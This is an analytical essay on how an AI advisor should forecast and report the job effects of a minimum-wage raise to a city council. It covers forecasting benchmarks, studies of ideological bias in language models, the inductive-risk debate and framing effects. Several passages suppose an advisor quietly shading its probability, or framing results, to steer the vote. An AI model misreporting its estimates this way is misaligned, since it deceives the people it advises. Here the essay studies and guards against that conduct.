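*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes ForecastBench's index, which converts Brier scores so that a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50 and one who is always certain and always right scores 100. Harford reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. A system at the superforecasters' level that shaded every forecast by five percentage points would lose only about 0.4 index points and still score far above ordinary people.

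The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, and the institute warns that the statistical adjustment linking them to newer questions grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the forecasters in that round worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. It also objects that few decision-makers need answers to questions such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

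Good Judgment also complains about copying. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, and one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), tested 527 entries against the prices they were shown and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it, after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions when they didn't see the price, barely better than always answering 50%. They scored 68.1 when they saw it, but submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. Dominus cautions that resembling a price doesn't prove copying, and the superforecasters saw prices too.

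A system that relies on market prices also repeats the markets' errors. *A Study from Tel Aviv University* (Avi Blizovsky, 2026, in Hebrew) reports on an analysis of more than a million forecasts from four platforms. The forecasts were accurate on average, but too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. The council also has no market for the wage ordinance, so an advisor's score on questions that have one may overstate how well it would do on the ordinance.

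The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline. A separate contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus already uses fresh human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions of this kind, but these contests don't measure whether a system's errors are politically biased.

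### Which way the errors point

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, measured the direction of language models' errors in economics. They took 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. Each finding links a cause to an outcome and records whether the original study found an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or a mixed effect. They gave twenty models a paragraph of background on each finding and asked them to predict the result.

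Lee and colleagues identified politically contested findings by asking four language models which result each of two camps would expect. The "intervention" camp favors government action to correct market failures and reduce inequality, and the "market" camp favors limited government and letting markets decide. The models did not see the results, but their prompt included the paper's title, which can reveal the result. Lee and colleagues took the models' majority answer as each camp's expectation and counted a finding as contested if the two camps' expectations differed. This produced 1,056 findings, about a tenth of the total. In one of the study's examples, the market camp expects a minimum wage increase to reduce hiring, while the intervention camp expects employment to hold up. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications and accepted 94% and 98% of them.

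The published result matched the intervention camp's expectation in 507 cases and the market camp's in 371. In the other 178, it matched neither. Lee and colleagues calculated two measures from the 878 matching cases:

accuracy gap = accuracy when the intervention camp was right − accuracy when the market camp was right

directional error = 100 × (errors toward intervention − errors toward market) / all errors

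If a model made 300 errors, with 150 toward the intervention camp's answer, 120 toward the market camp's and 30 toward neither, its directional error would be +10.

On average, the models were right 70.3% of the time when the intervention camp was right and 59.8% when the market camp was right, a gap of 10.5 points. The gap was positive for 17 of the 20 models, and directional error was positive for 15.

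| Model family | Models | Accuracy gap (points) | Directional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT | 5 | +9.7 to +17.2 | +0.8 to +7.4 |
| Anthropic Claude | 3 | −3.3 to +12.8 | −10.2 to +6.2 |
| Google Gemini | 2 | −0.4 to +9.8 | −7.3 to +10.7 |
| xAI Grok | 3 | +1.6 to +16.6 | −3.9 to +14.5 |
| Meta Llama | 4 | +9.3 to +17.3 | −3.9 to +12.5 |
| Alibaba Qwen | 3 | +15.0 to +20.3 | +9.6 to +16.9 |

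The gap averaged 8.5 points in the four closed-source families and 14.2 in the open-source Llama and Qwen. The three exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which did slightly better when the market camp was right. Newer models tended to be more balanced. By subject, the gap was 20.2 points in health care and 1.0 in trade, with labor economics in between.

To check whether the findings that favored the market camp were simply harder to predict, Lee and colleagues had a model rate the difficulty of every finding from 1 to 5, then paired findings from opposite sides that had the same topic and rating, 352 on each side. The gap shrank only to 9.5 points and stayed positive for the same 17 models. The number of models with positive directional error rose from 15 to 18, probably in part because pairing gave models equal chances to err in each direction. A model can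 err toward the intervention camp only when that camp is wrong, so the full set offered 371 chances for such errors and 507 for errors in the other direction.

### Values, training text or the literature

A gap like this doesn't by itself show that the models favor bigger government, because a forecaster with no political preference could produce one too. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the intervention camp was right in 57.7% of these cases (507 of 878) and guesses that camp's answer 57.7% of the time. It would be right in 57.7% of the cases that favored intervention and 42.3% of those that favored the market, a gap of 15.4 points. When the models' answers matched one of the two camps, they matched the intervention camp 59.5% of the time. Much of the gap could therefore come from applying a fair summary of past results to cases the models can't otherwise predict. Pairing findings by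 difficulty wouldn't remove this effect, because the models would still apply the same expectations.

Lee and colleagues point out that published results may be skewed even if every study is sound, because researchers choose which questions to study and journals choose which results to print. A model that learned from those journals could repeat the skew without adding any of its own. Adjusting for whether each result was positive, negative, null or mixed reduced the intervention advantage by about 11%, which suggests that the mix of published results explains only a little of it.

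Instruction tuning, the later training stage that teaches a model to follow requests, also seems to widen the gap. Lee and colleagues compared two Qwen models before and after this stage, and the gap grew from 11.5 to 16.4 points in one and from 9.9 to 20.3 in the other. Developers' or raters' values could enter during tuning, but two models from one company are weak evidence, and the comparison doesn't show what in the tuning widened the gap.

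The text a model reads can bias its forecast even when the model's values play no part. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) kept the models fixed and varied what they read before forecasting events in the war in Ukraine. On 65 questions about territory, three models that saw only market data put the chance of Russian gains 2.0 points too high on average, measured against later market prices. When they also read English-language news and traders' comments, the average error was 3.4 points. When this material shifted a forecast toward a Russian gain, the shift was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. A fourth model, whose training data already covered the outcomes, was misled about as often, so the researchers attribute the problem to the text. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the bias.

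The lean always favored the same side, but it accounted for only 2% to 9% of the models' total error, so ranking the models by accuracy would hardly reveal it. The market prices used as the benchmark also overstated Russian gains, so the true lean may have been larger.

How many voters like a candidate is a factual question, even though it sounds like a matter of values. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026), a study of the 2024 US presidential election, found a lean in language models' answers to it. The study compared daily predictions from nine versions of language models with five polls. All nine overestimated Kamala Harris's favorability. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and two models predicted well above 80%. For Donald Trump, the errors were typically 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on the poll. Giving models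 internet access did not reliably help.

Parikh and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of the models' own politics. The models estimated other people's opinions, and they had far more text about Trump, who had dominated the news for a decade, than about Harris as a candidate. The comparison is also imperfect because the models predicted how voters would answer after the election, while three of the five polls surveyed all adults months or weeks earlier. That mismatch could explain a difference of a few points, but hardly one of 20 or more. Some models refused to answer, and one refused for Harris but not for Trump, so the sample may favor models that are more likely to give confident numbers.

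A skewed estimate is a problem for the council whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Using more varied sources helped with the war forecasts, but it would do little to correct a model trained to please raters. Neither more varied sources nor a different training reward would recover results that journals never published. Testing a model's opinions for political slant can help separate these causes, but a model can have slanted opinions without making slanted forecasts, or the reverse.

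### "What if" forecasts never resolve

All of these tests depend on an answer that someone can look up. The council's forecast will never have one, even if the raise passes, because the number of jobs in two years won't show what the number would have been at 15 dollars.

One partial solution is to ask a conditional question, such as "If the council adopts the raise, will there be fewer low-paid jobs in two years than there are now?", and to score the answer only if the council adopts it. But scoring only in that case weakens the penalty for shading the estimate. If the chance of adoption is 10%, reporting 29% instead of 34% worsens the expected score by only 0.00025. An advisor opposed to the raise could exaggerate the danger and help defeat the raise, and the forecast would then never be scored.

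The answer to a conditional question can also reflect the conditions that led to a policy, not just the policy's effect. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of a bad economy that helps one party win an election and continues afterward. The answer to "If they win, will the economy be bad?" is yes, even if their winning does no harm. Similarly, cities may be more likely to raise the minimum wage during a boom, so employment could grow after most raises even if each raise eliminated some jobs.

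Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions, and AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to study this. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes, which lets them check causal forecasts. It is unclear how well skill in a game carries over to a labor market.

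Without an answer key, evaluators can test an advisor on policies that researchers have already studied, for instance by comparing cities that raised their minimum wage with similar cities that didn't. Lee and colleagues' method does this, and it is probably the best check available for the council. But it depends on the published literature, so it can't show whether that literature is skewed.

### A forecaster without aims

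Another approach is to build a system that has no incentive to bias its forecasts. LawZero, a research organization founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing one called the Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) first proposed it as a system that explains observations and estimates probabilities but has no lasting goals. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a design in which a generator proposes hypotheses and arguments and an estimator judges how probable they are. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because it checks whatever the generator produces.

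Two features of the training are meant to keep the estimator neutral. The first, contextualization, rewrites the training text to attribute each claim to its source. "The minimum wage destroys jobs" becomes a record that a certain person wrote this on a certain date. The record is true even if the claim is false, and the estimator has to use all the evidence to estimate whether the claim is true. A slogan repeated a thousand times would then be evidence mostly about the people repeating it.

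Consequence invariance means that training may not depend on how the system's estimates affect the world. An estimator trained this way would get no reward for leading the council to reject the raise with a gloomy forecast, or for pleasing the mayor with a cheerful one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a formal argument for the design, also rules out choosing between versions of the system based on their errors after release.

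If this worked, it would remove the incentive to report 29% while believing 34%. That would help because scoring alone can barely detect such shading, and can't detect it at all on questions that never resolve. The claim is still untested at scale. LawZero says its formal argument depends on assumptions and covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, not misuse, honest mistakes or larger systems built on the predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues also count forecasts that alter outcomes as an open problem.

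Slanted beliefs would be harder to remove. Before instruction tuning, the two Qwen models had been trained mainly to predict text and had not been rewarded for the effects of their answers, yet they already had accuracy gaps of about 10 and 12 points. Contextualization might narrow such a gap by making the estimator consider who made each claim, but attaching sources to published studies would not add the missing unpublished ones. The generator could also skew the estimate by leaving out possibilities. If it never suggested that employers might cut hours instead of jobs, the estimator might never consider that outcome.

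Fornasiere and colleagues think the questions and interests of human life rightly shape human science, and they don't offer their machine as a model for it. The council would still have to choose its own question and outcome measures. It would also have good reason to run Lee and colleagues' test on the estimator before relying on the 34%, because a system with no preference about wages could still have learned a skewed view of them.

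## Turning a probability into a plain statement

Most council members who ask the advisor whether the raise will eliminate more than 3,000 low-paid jobs in the city will expect a yes or a no. The advisor puts the chance at 34%. A proper scoring rule gives it a reason to report 34% if that is what it believes, but doesn't determine whether 34% is high enough to justify a warning. That decision involves inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Many philosophers think the argument from inductive risk is the best one against the value-free ideal.

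### Rudner's argument

The classic statement comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner wanted to show that value judgments belong to scientific method itself, and he found the usual arguments for this too weak. Showing that values guide the choice of problems, for instance, proves nothing about how scientists then solve them. Rudner's own argument has four steps:

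1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ordinary ethical sense of "bad".

People would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but they would need less certainty to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the builders of the first atomic bomb had been that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked how sure they needed to be.

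### Where the threshold comes from

The advisor can make two mistakes. It can warn of a loss above 3,000 jobs that doesn't happen (a false alarm), or fail to warn of one that does (a miss). A false alarm might scare the council away from a raise that would have helped nearly all of the city's low-paid workers. After a miss, the council might have set aside no money for people who lose their jobs. Let C_false alarm and C_miss stand for how bad these mistakes are, and assume that being right costs nothing. If p is the probability of the large loss, then

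expected cost of warning = (1 − p) × C_false alarm

expected cost of silence = p × C_miss

The advisor should warn when silence has the higher expected cost:

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false alarm

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for warning is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so an advisor that estimates a 34% probability should warn. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the advisor should not warn. The answer changes when a miss is about 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm (66 divided by 34), even though the evidence about the labor market stays the same.

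Only the ratio of the harms matters, so nobody has to put a price on a lost job. But an advisor can't avoid the ratio by ignoring the harms. If it stated only what it thought at least 95% probable, it would be treating a false statement as 19 times as bad as a wrongly withheld one (95 divided by 5). It wouldn't tell the council that the raise will reduce the number of jobs, because the chance of that is 79%. On this question the rule favors supporters of the raise, even though it looks like scientific caution.

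### Jeffrey's reply and Rudner's rejoinder

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting hypotheses requires value judgments and concluded that scientists should stop accepting them. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence that the batch is safe might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a single decision to accept or reject it would be wrong for one of them. Holding everyone to the strictest standard doesn't help, because that standard is too strict for the veterinarian. Jeffrey's solution is to give both of them the probability that the batch is safe and let each decide.

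The wage forecast also has several users. A job-training agency that can reserve places cheaply might want to act on a 10% chance of large job losses, while a council member might only want to hear about chances of at least 50%. Both can use the figure of 34%. If the advisor applied the council member's threshold and didn't report the forecast, the agency wouldn't reserve any places.

Jeffrey conceded that his proposal looked nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks list the laws of electrodynamics without a probability beside each. The proposal suits an AI advisor much better. Once the advisor has the bell curve, it can show the whole curve and calculate the chance of any level of job loss someone asks about, with almost no extra computation. It can also let each council member enter a cost ratio and see whether 34% is above the resulting threshold.

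Rudner had argued against this proposal three years before Jeffrey made it. He said that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so must still decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he listed the objection among difficulties that "may be fatal" to his own view, while insisting that they could not save Rudner's.

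For a single decision, Rudner's rejoinder is weaker than it looks. Suppose the advisor thinks the chance of the large loss is equally likely to be 24% or 44%. The average is 34%, and anyone who uses the threshold formula should act as they would on a firm 34%. The spread still matters to a council that could postpone the vote and collect more evidence, so the advisor should report it. The rejoinder still applies to how the advisor arrived at the figures, because averaging 24% and 44% doesn't explain why those were the two candidates.

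### Levi's purely epistemic threshold

The philosopher Isaac Levi objected to the last step of Rudner's argument. In *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960), he distinguished believing a hypothesis from acting on it. A doctor can believe that a vaccine is safe and still wait for another test before giving it to a child. Belief needs a threshold too, but Levi thought scientists could set it without considering practical consequences. In his later work, the threshold depends on how much someone cares about avoiding false beliefs compared with ending doubt. Both are epistemic aims, so the harm caused by a layoff doesn't affect the threshold.

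An AI advisor could follow Levi by using the same threshold, say 90%, on every subject. This would keep it from requiring more proof of bad news about policies it favors. But it would have no settled belief about whether more than 3,000 jobs would be lost (a 34% chance) or whether any would be (a 79% chance), and the council would still have to vote.

The larger problem is that telling the council something is an act. Brown's *For Values in Science* makes a similar point while criticizing recent defenses of the value-free ideal, including Henschen's *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, which revives Levi's distinction. Brown replies that scientific results circulate as public assertions, not private beliefs, and that people who assert things have to consider what follows if they are wrong. Even if Levi is right about what the advisor should believe, that doesn't settle what the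 advisor should tell the council.

### Choices made before there is a probability

Rudner placed the value judgment at the end of research, when a scientist accepts a result. Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists face the same problem much earlier. One of her examples was research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Pathologists disagreed about what the same slides of rat livers showed. Counting a borderline slide as cancerous makes needless regulation more likely, while leaving it out makes continued exposure to a carcinogen more likely. Researchers also had to choose a level of statistical significance and decide whether to assume that dioxins are harmless below some dose. Researchers have already made these choices by the time they report a probability, so reporting one doesn't leave the choices to policymakers.

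Douglas's argument is also more openly moral than Rudner's. She argues that everyone, including scientists, should consider the foreseeable harm their mistakes could do. Brown calls this the argument that defenders of the value-free ideal have to beat. It applies only when an error would have foreseeable consequences outside science, as an error in the wage forecast would. Even then, the possible harm should affect only how much evidence a pathologist asks for, not how she reads a slide.

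Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg extended the argument to climate models in *Value Judgements and the Estimation of Uncertainty in Climate Modelling* (2010). A global climate model contains decades of work by many people, who could not represent every process equally well. They prioritized some predictions, such as average temperature, partly because people cared about them. Those priorities affected which quantities the models predict well, and scientists now use sets of these models to estimate how uncertain the predictions are. Values can therefore influence the probabilities even if no modeler thought about the consequences of error. The modelers also made far too many choices for anyone to list them all for policymakers.

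Biddle and Winsberg give a good reason to doubt that the probabilities are free of values, but they don't measure how much values have shifted them. A team may have modeled one process before another because it had the right specialist or enough computing power, not because of its values. A rough estimate of uncertainty might also have come out the same either way.

The developers of an AI advisor likewise chose which text to collect and which answers to reward, and nobody on the council can reconstruct those choices. The advisor can, however, easily repeat the later steps of its own analysis. Suppose that ten choices of data or method could each reasonably go either way, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of the forecast. A human team might run a few of them, but an AI advisor could run them all and report, say, that the chance of losing more than 3,000 jobs ranges from 22% to 47%. A council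 member who wants a warning whenever that chance is above 20% could then stop worrying about those ten choices, because every version is above the threshold. Running every version doesn't show the effect of a choice that nobody thought to include.

### Hedging until the claim is safe

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, thinks advisors can avoid the problem by claiming less. He takes the critics to assume that useful advice has to consist of plain hypotheses, such as "dioxins cause cancer". He agrees that if this were true, scientists would have to choose which risks of error to accept, and could not make that choice from the evidence alone. But policymakers can also use hedged findings. A scientist can give a range, show results from several models, or report only that the evidence doesn't rule something out. Betz would keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the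 facts people already rely on without question, such as that plutonium is toxic or that Africa is larger than Australia.

Jeffrey wanted a probability for every hypothesis, but Betz doesn't think scientists always have one to give. He models his approach on a guidance note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, issued to its authors in 2010. The note distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the lowest, scientists can report little more than their poor understanding of a process. In the next three, they can report whether a quantity will rise or fall, its order of magnitude, or a range for it. In the highest two, they can give a probability or a full distribution. If the council's advisor couldn't defend 34%, it could report a range of 20% to 50%. If it couldn't defend that range either, it could report that a loss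 of more than 3,000 jobs is possible.

O'Reilly's *Uncertainty* describes two scales that the IPCC uses to keep its wording consistent. The confidence scale is qualitative and depends on the evidence and on how far experts agree. The likelihood scale assigns a range of probabilities to each of a few standard terms. The table applies the main terms to the council's bell curve, with the same assumptions about pay as before.

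| IPCC term | Probability | Example from the council's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Total pay rises (above 99%) |
| Very likely | 90–100% | The city loses no more than 6,000 jobs (95%) |
| Likely | 66–100% | The city loses at least some jobs (79%) |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | The city loses more than 3,000 jobs (34%) |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | The number of jobs rises (21%) |
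| Very unlikely | 0–10% | The city loses more than 6,000 jobs (5%) |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Total pay falls (below 1%) |

The ranges overlap, and the examples use the narrowest term that fits. A net loss, at 79%, is "likely", and it would still be "likely" but not "very likely" if the mean forecast were anywhere from about 1,030 to 3,200 lost jobs.

The 34% is just above the boundary between "unlikely" and "about as likely as not". If the mean moved from 2,000 lost jobs to 1,850, the chance of losing more than 3,000 would fall to 32%, and the term would change to "unlikely". A difference of 150 jobs among 100,000 workers is far too small to matter to the vote, but the two terms give very different impressions. The IPCC treats its boundaries as fuzzy for this reason, and it asks authors to report a full distribution when they can defend one. The advisor has a full distribution,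 so it should give the number first and use the term, if at all, to explain the number.

### Objections to hedging

Douglas anticipated Betz's defense in her 2009 book. She thought that a scientist who reports an uncertainty has to decide that the report is accurate enough, and that this is also a moral judgment because it depends on what could go wrong if the report is off. Betz replies that some hedged claims leave no doubt worth worrying about. He seems right about the weakest claims. Nobody needs to weigh the consequences of being wrong before telling the council that the raise could reduce the number of jobs.

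But the council already knew this. Brown describes a trade-off between certainty and informativeness, and argues that choosing a balance between them requires a value judgment. An advisor that says "possible" instead of "34%" is less likely to be wrong, but the council then can't compare the chance with any threshold. If the advisor can defend 34%, or even a range of 20% to 50%, saying only "possible" withholds information the council needs.

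A different objection concerns the scale itself. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, argues that advisors have to convert their beliefs into whatever form of report their audience uses, and that this conversion involves value judgments. Suppose the advisor's evidence supports anything from 28% to 40% for the large job loss. "Unlikely" might make the council too relaxed, while "about as likely as not" might alarm it unnecessarily. The evidence fits both terms, so an advisor who must pick one has to consider which mistake would be worse. An AI advisor that isn't limited to the scale can avoid this choice by reporting the range, unless the council's briefing form has room for only one term or number.

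Readers also interpret the terms differently than the IPCC intends. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. People generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions, so they would tend to read "very likely" as too low and "very unlikely" as too high. Printing the numerical range next to each term brought their interpretations closer to the IPCC's. An AI advisor could easily do the same. An advisor that writes "likely" without a published scale is in a worse position than the IPCC, because readers have no definition to check.

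*Making Uncertainties Explicit*, a chapter on the limits of Jeffrey's proposal, concludes that scientists can achieve what Jeffrey wanted when their choices of method add little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the report. According to the chapter, climate science does not meet these conditions. A forecast for a divided council probably doesn't either, since each side has a motive to quote whichever figure helps it.

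### What an AI advisor still has to decide

Even with ample computing power, an AI advisor has to decide when to stop looking for evidence. Another hour of searching might change the 34%, but the council is waiting, and how long it should wait depends on how bad a mistake would be. The advisor can also bias the estimate by double-checking only alarming results, because it will then find more reasons to discount bad news than good news. A fixed rule would prevent this, such as stopping once ten more studies in a row have moved the estimate by less than one percentage point in total, in either direction. Someone still has to choose the numbers in the rule, and the council could do so in advance.

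The advisor also has to leave out some sources. Suppose it excludes unpublished working papers because nobody has reviewed them, and including them would raise the mean from 2,000 lost jobs to 2,600 and the chance of losing more than 3,000 from 34% to 44%. That would change the answer for a council member whose threshold is 40%. Excluding weak studies is sound epistemic practice, but deciding how weak is too weak raises Rudner's question again. When the exclusion matters this much, the advisor should give both figures.

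Finally, if somebody wants the result in a sentence, the advisor could write, "There is about a one-in-three chance that the city will lose more than 3,000 low-paid jobs because of the raise." This doesn't accept or reject the hypothesis, but it does depend on the cutoff. The same curve gives a 66% chance of losing more than 1,000 jobs and a 12% chance of losing more than 5,000, so an advisor that picked its own cutoff could make the raise sound dangerous or safe. The council should state what size of loss it cares about before it sees the forecast.

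Dressel's *Inductive risk* asks how much of Rudner's argument would survive for a "perfect scientist" who follows the rules of probability and maximizes expected value. Dressel concludes that inductive risk doesn't force such a scientist to make non-epistemic value judgments, at least not in a way that refutes the value-free ideal, but that the scientist sometimes should make them. Likewise, nothing compels the AI advisor to add a warning to its bell curve, but if it had good reason to think the council would overlook a one-in-three chance of serious harm, sending the curve without comment could be irresponsible.

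### Pursuing an ideal out of reach

Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, concede that value-free science may be impossible and even undesirable, but argue that scientists should still act as if science should be value-free. By this they mean that scientists should look for "bifurcation points", where people with different values would draw incompatible conclusions from the same evidence, and remove as many as possible. They don't mean that scientists should pretend science is already value-free, which would only hide the values at work.

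At 34%, council members with thresholds of 20% and 50% disagree about whether the evidence justifies a warning. Menon and Stegenga suggest two ways to resolve such a disagreement. One is to strengthen the evidence until the probability is above or below both thresholds. If better studies cut the standard deviation from 2,500 to 1,000 jobs without changing the mean, the chance of losing more than 3,000 jobs would fall to 16%, and neither member would want a warning. The other is Jeffrey's method of reporting the probability and deferring the decision. The advisor could add that a warning is justified for anyone who thinks a miss is at least twice as bad as a false alarm. Both members can accept that statement, whatever they think of the raise.

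Both methods have limits. Better studies take time and money, some experiments would be unethical, and a heavily hedged report may be useless. Scientists should therefore remove value influences only as far as these limits allow. Menon and Stegenga use a story to explain why scientists should still aim at complete value freedom. Treasure lies in a featureless desert, at the reachable spot nearest a giant red rock. Nobody can reach the rock, and nobody would want to, because it is covered in snakes. But walking toward it is the only way to find the treasure. Similarly, scientists can't identify the least value-laden version of their work in advance, and new methods keep changing what it is. Randomized trials, for instance, removed biases that researchers had hardly been able to describe before.

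AI advisors strengthen this case, because cheap deferral leaves them less excuse for deciding on the council's behalf.

Brown thinks that defenses of this kind fail. Menon and Stegenga argue in part that values make science less reliable, and they cite the Soviet campaign against genetics under Trofim Lysenko and the male bias in early primate research. Brown answers that the main trouble in Lysenko's case was a brutal dictatorship that crushed dissent, and that primatology improved when researchers with better values challenged the old ones. He also objects that the ideal undermines itself. Scientists have to use values to decide whether removing a value influence is worthwhile, and since they can't tell beforehand when it will be, they have to keep weighing values throughout their work. He thinks Menon and Stegenga have made a sensible proposal for managing values but mislabeled it as a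 defense of value freedom.

Menon and Stegenga have a partial answer. They distinguish values that limit an inquiry from values that change what someone concludes from given evidence. For example, two people can disagree about how much detail a report needs before either has seen any data, so they aren't disagreeing about what the data show. The council can set the search time, the rules for excluding sources and the level of detail in advance, and the AI advisor can apply them without asking which side the result will help.

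Brown's objection is stronger when something happens that no rule covers. Suppose an hour before the vote, the advisor finds a single unchecked study that predicts far larger job losses. Reporting it might lead the council to reject the raise because of an error, and omitting it might leave the council unaware of a real danger. The best the advisor can do is probably to label the study as unchecked and give the forecast with and without it. But it would not interrupt the council for every unchecked study, and by interrupting for this one, it has judged that missing a real danger would be worse than raising a false alarm.

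## Presenting the forecast: emphasis, order, and gains or losses

Even with a fair question, an unbiased estimate and a cutoff that the council chose itself, the advisor still has to write up the result. It can help either side without changing a number. Here is the middle of the wage forecast, written twice:

> Of every 100 low-paid workers, 98 keep their jobs and earn an average of $3,000 more a year. The other 2 lose their jobs, at an average cost of $32,000 a year.

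> 2,000 people lose their jobs, and they lose an average of 32,000 dollars a year. The other 98,000 low-paid workers earn an average of 3,000 dollars more.

Anyone who knows that the city has 100,000 of these workers can work out either version from the other, but a council member who read only the first would probably view the raise more favorably than one who read only the second. Psychologists call this framing, which means presenting the same facts with a different wording, emphasis, order or reference point.

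### Five devices

The two versions differ in several ways at once, but an advisor could use each device below separately. Every entry about the forecast is true.

| Device | Favors the raise | Favors keeping 15 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point | "At 15 dollars, 98,000 workers miss out on 3,000 dollars a year" | "At 20 dollars, 2,000 workers lose the jobs they have" |
| Order | Pay first, jobs second | Jobs first, pay second |
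| Emphasis | A headline about total pay | A headline about job losses |
| Example | A cashier who can give up her second job | A cook whose restaurant closes |
| Rounding | "About a third" for the 34% chance of losing more than 3,000 jobs | "More than a third" for the same chance |

The reference point is the situation readers compare outcomes with, so better outcomes count as gains and worse ones as losses. Unlike a change of baseline, a change of reference point leaves the forecast's numbers the same and affects only which ones look like losses.

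An advisor that uses stories about winners and losers as examples has to decide what their ratio should reflect, and no ratio is obviously fair. Telling one story of each gives both outcomes equal space, even though the winners outnumber the losers 49 to 1. Matching the dollars gained and lost would take four or five stories about winners for every story about a loser.

### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives the best-known evidence that wording can reverse a choice. In the experiment, students imagined a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programs. One group of 152 read that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under program C, while under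 program D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

A and C describe the same outcome, and so do B and D. But 72% of the first group chose the certain option, compared with 22% of the second.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of risky choice, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, and 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths. People also give losses more weight than gains of the same size.

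If the theory applies to the council, describing 15 dollars as a certain loss of 3,000 dollars a year for most low-paid workers should make members more willing to gamble on the raise. The two versions of the forecast also resemble a simpler kind of framing, in which the same option gets either a favorable or an unfavorable label. For example, people rate ground beef more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than "25% fat".

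### Do the two wordings mean the same thing?

The psychologist David Mandel doubts that Tversky and Kahneman's readers contradicted themselves. In one experiment in his *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015), 64% of people took the number in the certain option to mean "at least", and only 30% took it to mean "exactly". Saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so preferring the first isn't irrational. The framing effect appeared only among people who read the number as "at least". It disappeared when the options gave both halves of the outcome, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved".

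Later tests have given this explanation less support. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated another of Mandel's experiments with about two and a half times as many people and found a strong framing effect even with the wording "exactly 200". DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 81 variants of the problem and found that the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether each option mentions the good half of the outcome, the bad half or both. But a larger follow-up, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (DeKay, 2026), still found framing effects among the 477 of its 1,697 participants who chose between fully described options. Giving both halves is therefore good practice, but it doesn't reliably eliminate framing effects.

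The council's advisor can keep readers from taking "2,000" to mean "at least 2,000" by also giving the 80% interval. Writing "exactly 2,000" would be wrong, because 2,000 is only the mean of a wide distribution.

### What a choice of wording reveals

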